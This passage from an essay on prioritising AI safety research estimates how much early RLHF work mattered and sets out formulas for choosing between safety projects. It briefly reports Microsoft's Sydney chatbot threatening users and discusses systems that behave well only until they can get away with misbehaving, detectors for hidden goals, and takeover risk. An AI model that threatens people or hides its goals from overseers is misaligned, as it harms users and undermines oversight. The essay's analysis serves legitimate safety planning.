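The gap also depends on whether companies could have managed without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. OpenAI had released a supervised model, text-davinci-002, and then an RLHF model, text-davinci-003. The side-by-side comparisons he had seen suggested real but modest differences between them. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become.

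Habryka replied that good training conversations are hard to write, and that RLHF gives developers finer control, for example over whether a chatbot makes controversial statements. He thought such statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought it was that their underlying models were far weaker.

Habryka later found an apparent natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which threatened users soon after its release in February 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 from OpenAI and rushed it out with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4, but the lack of RLHF is Branwen's inference. It is a reasonable one, because a Microsoft manager described the training at length without mentioning reinforcement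 learning, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training.

Habryka concluded that Microsoft's Sydney, built with the next best technology after RLHF, was not commercially viable. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, pointing out that Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers had not used RLHF either. Habryka found this explanation plausible but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that with more supervised training alone, Microsoft's chatbot would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT. Sydney could also search the web, so users could influence it by posting text online for it to find. Sydney and ChatGPT therefore differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF.

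Sydney is better evidence about demand. By 1 March, a Microsoft manager was listing RLHF-trained models among the changes in an update, so Microsoft apparently turned to RLHF within weeks of its chatbot's embarrassing behavior. It could do this quickly because OpenAI had already spent years on the method. Branwen thought six months would be a short time to reproduce that work. Without OpenAI's research, T0 might have depended on how long a company needed to build RLHF after its first bad launch.

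Part of the dispute may be about the target level. One commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning differ modestly in how often they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones. Branwen warned that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave once people try to abuse it. If they are right, supervised fine-tuning would have produced a generally helpful assistant at about the same time as RLHF, but it could have taken years longer to produce one that almost never threatens anyone.

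### What the head start was for

Even if early work brought RLHF forward by several years, it would have prevented little catastrophic risk. Christiano said in the interview that GPT-4 could do real harm but not much catastrophic harm, so the danger date had not arrived by late 2023. Under the basic formula, early RLHF would get credit mainly for preventing ordinary harms, such as abusive or misleading answers.

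Christiano justifies his work on RLHF by the research it made possible. He expected RLHF to fail in important ways as systems became more capable, because people would struggle to judge complicated work and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted researchers to start on those problems sooner. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in how it would fail. The 2017 paper estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

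Several proposals for supervising more capable systems build directly on RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which made the better case. Recursive reward modelling, part of the agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), uses AI systems to help people judge tasks too hard for them to judge alone. Christiano also argued that building a simple system shows which of its predicted failures are real. He thought much of the older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed impossibly large amounts of human feedback, so finding out that it didn't helped people choose better problems.

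RLHF was therefore an early step in a series, like the detector in the previous section's example, and its main value depended on whether its absence was delaying the later steps.

### A hundredfold error in model size

Christiano found one argument against his work's impact most compelling, which was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. On this argument, researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. Christiano had expected debate, and related methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to produce interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by about two orders of magnitude.

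The number of years this represents depends on whether the training text must grow with the model. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so a model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times the compute. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the larger model would need 10,000 times the compute. The table uses the growth rates given earlier, which are 5× a year for training compute alone and 15× a year with better algorithms.

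| How the model grows | Extra compute | Years at 5× a year | Years at 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times larger, same text | 100× | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 times larger, 100 times the text | 10,000× | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The first row fits Christiano's account better. Curie had roughly 7 billion parameters by outside estimates, so a model a hundred times larger would be about four times the size of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Counting from GPT-3's release in mid-2020, suitable models would then have arrived between early 2022 and spring 2023.

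A delay of that length could eliminate the head start. Suppose RLHF was ready for this follow-up research in mid-2020 and would otherwise have been ready in mid-2022. If Curie had been large enough, researchers could have started on debate two years early. If debate needed models that arrived in spring 2023, they would have started then in either case, and the early work on RLHF would not have brought debate forward. But if RLHF would otherwise have taken until mid-2025, researchers could still have started on debate a little over two years early. The size of Christiano's error therefore matters most if he was also right that others would soon have developed RLHF.

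Some of the benefit did not depend on debate working. OpenAI's researchers gained experience and built infrastructure for training language models on human feedback, and showed sceptics that such training was affordable.

### Days or weeks of faster AI progress

RLHF also made AI systems more useful, which may have brought powerful AI closer. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, so the two figures are consistent.

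Habryka was more worried about ChatGPT. He estimated that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Once this was clear, Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

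They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

These estimates measure how much sooner powerful AI arrives, while the gap measures how much sooner a safety property arrives. A planner therefore can't simply subtract eight weeks from a two-year gap, and has to convert both into risk first. The table converts the acceleration, using the hypothetical launch from the previous section, which has a 20% chance of catastrophe that falls by a tenth with each year of preparation.

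| Estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Added risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | A few days | About 0.02 points |
| Christiano, for the ChatGPT release | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.04 to 0.16 points |
| Habryka, for the ChatGPT release | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.33 to 0.66 points |

RLHF is responsible for only part of the estimated time lost to ChatGPT. If it accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks. If Christiano is right that supervised fine-tuning would have worked almost as well, its share is very small.

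Suppose research building on RLHF accounts for a tenth of the yearly fall in launch risk. Bringing that research forward by ten weeks then offsets one week of faster AI progress. If RLHF sped up AI progress by four days, it had to bring the later research forward by about six weeks to be worthwhile. If it sped up progress by four to eight weeks, it had to bring that research forward by nine to eighteen months, which is hard to believe if the research depended on larger models anyway.

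Habryka's figures may be too high. Christiano argued that the public would have noticed the progress in language models anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so ChatGPT's effect should be measured by how much earlier it brought the investment. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought the extra investment forward by fifteen weeks, and powerful AI by less, because progress also depends on other things. The top of Habryka's range can be right only if ChatGPT had a lasting effect, such as a worse race between companies, which he feared.

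Slower progress later may also offset some of the acceleration, as in the earlier discussion of overhangs. Christiano guessed in the interview that if progress were slowed by a year now, faster progress later would make up half to two-thirds of that year. If the same holds in reverse, an acceleration of 8 to 16 weeks shrinks to about three to eight weeks.

### Estimating a speed-up after the fact

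The default date remains uncertain even in hindsight. OpenAI published its method, some of its staff left for Anthropic, and other companies could copy ChatGPT once it had succeeded, so nobody can now observe how long an independent team would have taken. The more influential a project is, the sooner there are no independent teams to compare it with.

It can even be hard to tell which method caused an effect. Some critics blamed RLHF for making models' answers less varied, citing a well-known post about text-davinci-002. A later commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF.

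People can also assign too much credit. Christiano complained that if observers attributed effects as large as Habryka's estimate to GPT-3, Google's decisions and every other important event, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. He later noted a partial defence of Habryka's estimate. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

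Habryka recalled that in earlier arguments, people who worked on RLHF had said it might well not happen without them, so they did not answer the charge of speeding up AI by saying that others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it. Whoever is right, a planner should use the same default date, T0, for the benefits and the costs. If another team would have developed RLHF six months later, safety researchers gained at most six months and AI companies gained at most six months of better products. A later T0 tends to increase both, so the dispute over the date matters more for judging how much RLHF mattered than for judging whether it was good.

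Whether the early work on RLHF was good depends largely on who could use the head start first. Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, so for the first few years the head start did little to speed up AI companies. Those were the best years for safety researchers to get ahead, but the models they needed for research on debate did not exist yet.

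## Choosing between research projects

The bitter lesson suggests choosing problems that larger models will still have. A planner can test that advice on two projects by valuing both in percentage points of risk avoided.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same and reduce the risk of the same catastrophe. Project A makes models truthful, which removes 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, and scale would do the same one year later. Project B tries to build a detector for hidden goals, which would remove 1 point a year. Nothing else would deliver the detector within ten years, which is as far ahead as the funder looks. Project A is certain to succeed, and Project B succeeds with probability p. By the short formula:

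Value of A = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points

Value of B = p × 1 × 10 = 10p points

Projects A and B tie when p is 5%. In general, B's break-even chance of success is the product of A's attributable risk and A's gap, divided by the product of B's attributable risk and B's gap.

The exact formula raises the threshold slightly, to 5.7% if the total hazard is 2% a year. Cost and competition can raise it much more. If B costs three times as much as A, B needs a 15% chance of success. If other teams have a 10% chance each year of building the detector, B's expected gap falls to 6.2 years and the threshold rises to 8%. If their chance is 50% a year, the threshold is about 35%.

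The next table starts from a 10% chance of success for B, which makes B worth twice as much as A. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | B's value as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|
| A's gap | 3 months to 3 years | 8 down to 0.7 |
| B's gap | 2 to 10 years | 0.4 to 2 |
| Both attributable risks together | A tenth of the original to twice the original | About 2 throughout |
| B's attributable risk alone | 0.3 to 3 points a year | 0.6 to 6 |
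| B's chance of success | 1% to 30% | 0.2 to 6 |

B's chance of success affects the ranking most, because its highest value is thirty times its lowest. A's gap comes second, with a twelvefold range. These ranges are invented, but guesses about speculative research tend to vary more than guesses about a default date a few years away.

The overall level of danger makes almost no difference to the ranking, since it multiplies the value of both projects. Two people whose estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe differ tenfold can still agree on which project to fund, though they may disagree about whether to fund either one instead of preventing ordinary dosing errors.

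### Adding money to a field

Most funders add to research that others already pay for. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, valued such additions by how much sooner they bring a solution. If a field spends R dollars in the year when it would have found the solution, one extra dollar now brings the solution forward by 1/R years. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives:

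Benefit per extra dollar ≈ p × B / (R × ln m)

Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown m-fold. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar would then bring society about $22. Because the estimate depends on the logarithm of m, it is not very sensitive to a bad guess about difficulty. If a 50% chance of success required total spending to grow 10,000-fold instead of a hundredfold, the estimate would only halve.

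The formula doesn't account for the default date, when scale alone would deliver the property, but a planner can include it by counting only the solutions that the field would have found before then. Suppose spending grows by 10% a year. An extra dollar is then worth about 25% of what the formula gives if the default date is three years away, and about 61% if it is ten years away. Between two otherwise identical fields, money therefore does about two and a half times as much good in the one with the later date. A tenfold difference in current spending would outweigh that, so an extra dollar can still do more good on a neglected problem that scale will solve soon than on a crowded one that scale will take longer to solve.

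### When to do the work

Ord's 2014 essay lists five effects of timing. Four of them (course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth) favour starting early, while nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will need, favours waiting.

Nearsightedness hardly affects Project A, because the funder can already test models for truthfulness and the work will be out of date in a year anyway. Nearsightedness is a serious problem for Project B, because a detector designed for today's models might not work on the models of 2033.

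Course setting means finding out which direction is best and moving towards it, and it is worth more the earlier it happens. Examples include measuring whether a safety property improves with scale and running a pilot study. Suppose B's 10% chance of success is the average of two equally likely cases, one with a 1% chance and one with a 19% chance. Without more information, the funder backs B and expects to avoid 1.0 point of risk. If a pilot could reveal which case is true, the funder would switch to A in the bad case and avoid 0.5 points, and stay with B in the good case and avoid 1.9. The average is 1.2, so the pilot is worth 0.2 points, or two-fifths of the value of Project A.

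Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as training or a better-run organisation. Growth covers work that brings in more people or money. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Both self-improvement and growth take time to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts past growth in the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, one researcher becomes 1.3 to 2 researchers in three years and 2.6 to 9 in ten. Recruiting people to work on a property that scaling will produce in three years is therefore a poor use of time, unless the recruits can move to other work afterwards.

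If the detector needs several stages of research, serial depth favours B, but Ord noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of only a couple of years. A long line of research may also be worth starting even if people won't have time to finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* discusses starting it now so that AI agents can continue it within a few years.

Ord concluded that people should mostly build up their knowledge, skills and numbers first and leave research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable among academics.

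### The case for preparing for early dates

Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that Ord's advice leaves out uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives in forty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in five.

The first of Cotton-Barratt's two models, whose results appeared earlier, compares one unit of work aimed at AI arriving soon (within 20 years) with one aimed at AI arriving later (in the 50 years after that). It multiplies three ratios:

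Value of soon work / value of later work = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

The first ratio compares how likely the two scenarios are. The second compares how relevant present work will be, which allows for nearsightedness. The third compares the total work people will have done by the time each scenario needs a solution, and it is inverted because an extra unit of work is less useful when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of success, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work. The median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3 in favour of the soon scenario.

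A default date adds a fourth ratio, which is the chance that scaling has not yet produced the property when the danger arrives in the soon scenario, divided by the same chance in the later scenario. If those chances are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4 and the result rises from 3.3 to about 13. If scaling never produces the property, the ratio is 1 and the result stays at 3.3. The argument for early work is therefore strongest for properties like A's, provided the work finishes before the early danger arrives.

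The argument is weaker if work today attracts more work later, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. That is plausible for a new research field, but less so for a project to correct false answers about drug interactions.

### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

AI timelines are forecasts of how long AI will take to transform the world. Many people in AI safety argue that the same effort has more effect on the outcome if timelines are short, because fewer people will have had time to help and the danger will probably be greater.

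Forethought disputes that this settles the matter. It compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so Forethought multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the analysis, estimated that this value is roughly 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, which carries a higher risk that a handful of people seize control of nearly everything. The value is lowest in the 2045 world, or about the same as in the 2027 world, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

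On these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well be able to do that. It doubts that funders can, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. The estimates are fragile, and Forethought says making them on a different day could have reversed the order of the first two worlds.

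A post on the blog Multiplier shows how much such weights can matter. It considers whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. If 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029, which is the post's initial guess, the degree is worth it. But if work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 counts a third as much, the share for the years before 2029 rises to 44% and the degree is no longer worth it. The post warns that the weights may be totally wrong.

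Applying the same weights to the two projects raises B's break-even chance of success from 5% to 17% if A's one-year gap falls in 2028 and B's ten-year gap starts in 2029. A is then worth 1.5 weighted points and B about 8.7p, where p is B's chance of success.

But the funder shouldn't simply multiply by these weights, because the calculation already includes some of the reasons for them. If few other teams are working on a property, T0 is later and the gap is longer. If the early years are more dangerous, the hazard rate for those years is higher. A leverage weight for neglect or danger would count these effects twice. The funder can still add a weight for something the calculation omits, such as Forethought's difference in the value of the future.

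Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists further reasons to prepare for short or long timelines. In favour of short ones, what will help in the near future is easier to predict, and someone who prepares for short timelines can change plans if AI takes longer, while the reverse is harder. In favour of long ones, many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. If the overall risk is low, most of it probably lies in the worlds where AI arrives unusually fast, which favours preparing for those, but if the risk is very high, the worlds that can still be saved may be the slow ones. Delaney leans towards short timelines but suggests only a moderate shift, to dates with about a 30% chance of proving too late.

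In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also thinks people in AI safety may be neglecting slow projects. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview summary, reports that Ord accepts a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. A project with ten times the impact would easily make up for that loss. For Project B, such a loss raises the break-even chance from 5% to between 6% and 10%. This change is smaller than the one from Multiplier's weights, and probably a better guide, because it corrects only for the research arriving too late.

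The choice of project can also matter more than the schedule of spending. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively advised funders to spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In most of the paper's cases, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

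### Estimates that differ a thousandfold

A sceptic could reasonably say that all these inputs are guesses and that multiplying them compounds their errors. In Cotton-Barratt's own survey, combining the lowest answers for the three ratios gives 0.12 in favour of the soon scenario, and combining the highest gives 153, a difference of more than a thousandfold. There may be no respondent who gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but the range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

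The funder only needs to know whether B's chance of success is above 5%, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If every informed guess falls between 15% and 40%, or between 0.1% and 1%, the decision is clear despite the disagreement. If the guesses run from 2% to 12%, neither project is clearly better on present knowledge, and the funder should look for a cheap pilot study or decide on other grounds.

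People can also agree more closely on a comparison than on the estimates behind it. Forethought's estimates of the value of the future in the 2027 world differ almost fivefold (0.21 and 0.044, where 1 is the best case). But the ratios between the 2035 and 2027 worlds are 1.3 and 1.5, because each author was optimistic or pessimistic about both worlds. The funder can get the same benefit by having the same people estimate both projects.

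When the uncertainty is large, a range conveys it better than a single score. Suppose the funder's best guess is that B is worth twice as much as A, with a 90% range from a tenth as much to forty times as much. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 65% chance that B is better. B's average value is about ten times A's, but much of that average comes from a few very optimistic cases. The funder should check whether anyone can defend those cases before relying on it.

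A large funder can also divide its money between fields. Cotton-Barratt argued in a post on research fields that the expected benefits of research often rise with the logarithm of the resources invested. If that holds for two fields and one funder pays for both, the funder should split the money in proportion to their importance. A field judged twice as important as the other should get two-thirds of the budget. If the judgment was wrong and the fields are equally important, this split loses far less of the possible benefit than giving one field everything.

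### Researchers who favour their own field

The people who know most about a safety property usually work on it. They may sincerely believe that lacking it is unusually dangerous, that scaling won't produce it and that their approach will work. If a researcher overstates the attributable risk, the gap and the chance of success by 50% each, none of the three numbers would seem outrageous to a reviewer, but the project would look 3.4 times as valuable as it is.

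The project with the highest score is likely to be overestimated, even when nobody is biased. If ten projects are equally good and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the one with the highest score will look about three times as good as it is. A funder should expect the top project to be worth less than its score, and should discount it more if its inputs are less certain.

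A funder can limit how much applicants bias the estimates used to compare their projects. One group of forecasters can set the default dates and hazard rates for all the projects, so that applicants argue only about their own methods. A researcher from a competing field can estimate the chance of success. The funder can also wait to publish the break-even chance until it has collected the estimates, since an applicant who knows that a 5% chance is enough to win the grant can easily claim 6%.

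Recording forecasts in advance makes it possible to check them later. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil published probability distributions for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Ord later reported that the two at opposite ends of the debate had moved closer together, Kokotajlo to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. The pharmacy vendor could usefully forecast the false-answer rate of next year's assistant without a special project. If the rate falls much faster than forecast, T0 is closer than the funder thought, and the project may no longer be worth finishing.

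Estimates of small chances of success are much harder to check. If a funder backs 20 projects with a 5% chance each, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail even if the estimates are correct. The chance of 60 failures in a row is under 5%, so a funder who sees that many has good reason to think the estimates were too high. Most funders won't back that many similar projects, so they also need forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether the detector finds a goal that testers have planted in a small model.

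Fear of embarrassment can bias people in the other direction. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if there is a 1% chance of AI arriving soon, anyone who prepares for it will probably look foolish afterwards. Ord similarly warns people against choosing the plan they would least regret over the one with the most expected impact. A written forecast helps here too, because it shows that the researcher expected to be wrong most of the time and had a reason to try.

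### Skill and fit

Even a correct ranking of projects may be wrong for a particular researcher, because it compares what whole projects achieve rather than what that researcher would add to each. Suppose joining Project B would raise its chance of success from 5% to 6%, which is worth 0.1 points, while joining Project A would bring truthfulness forward by another two months, which is worth 0.08. The two are nearly equal for this researcher, but a specialist in truthfulness who could bring it forward by four months would add 0.17 points to A and should probably join it.

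For the same reason, timelines affect people differently. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if the two groups agree about the dates. Ord also recommends specialising, since each plausible date needs someone preparing for it but no one has to prepare for all of them.

This limits how useful a published ranking can be, but researchers can still do the break-even calculation with their own numbers instead of averages. They can easily get those numbers wrong, since people tend to think they are best at what they already do. Two months' trial work on each project would give better evidence than introspection. The researcher should also ask each team whom it would hire instead. If the next candidate for Project A would save three months, the specialist adds only one more month, worth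 0.04 points, and Project B may be the better choice after all.
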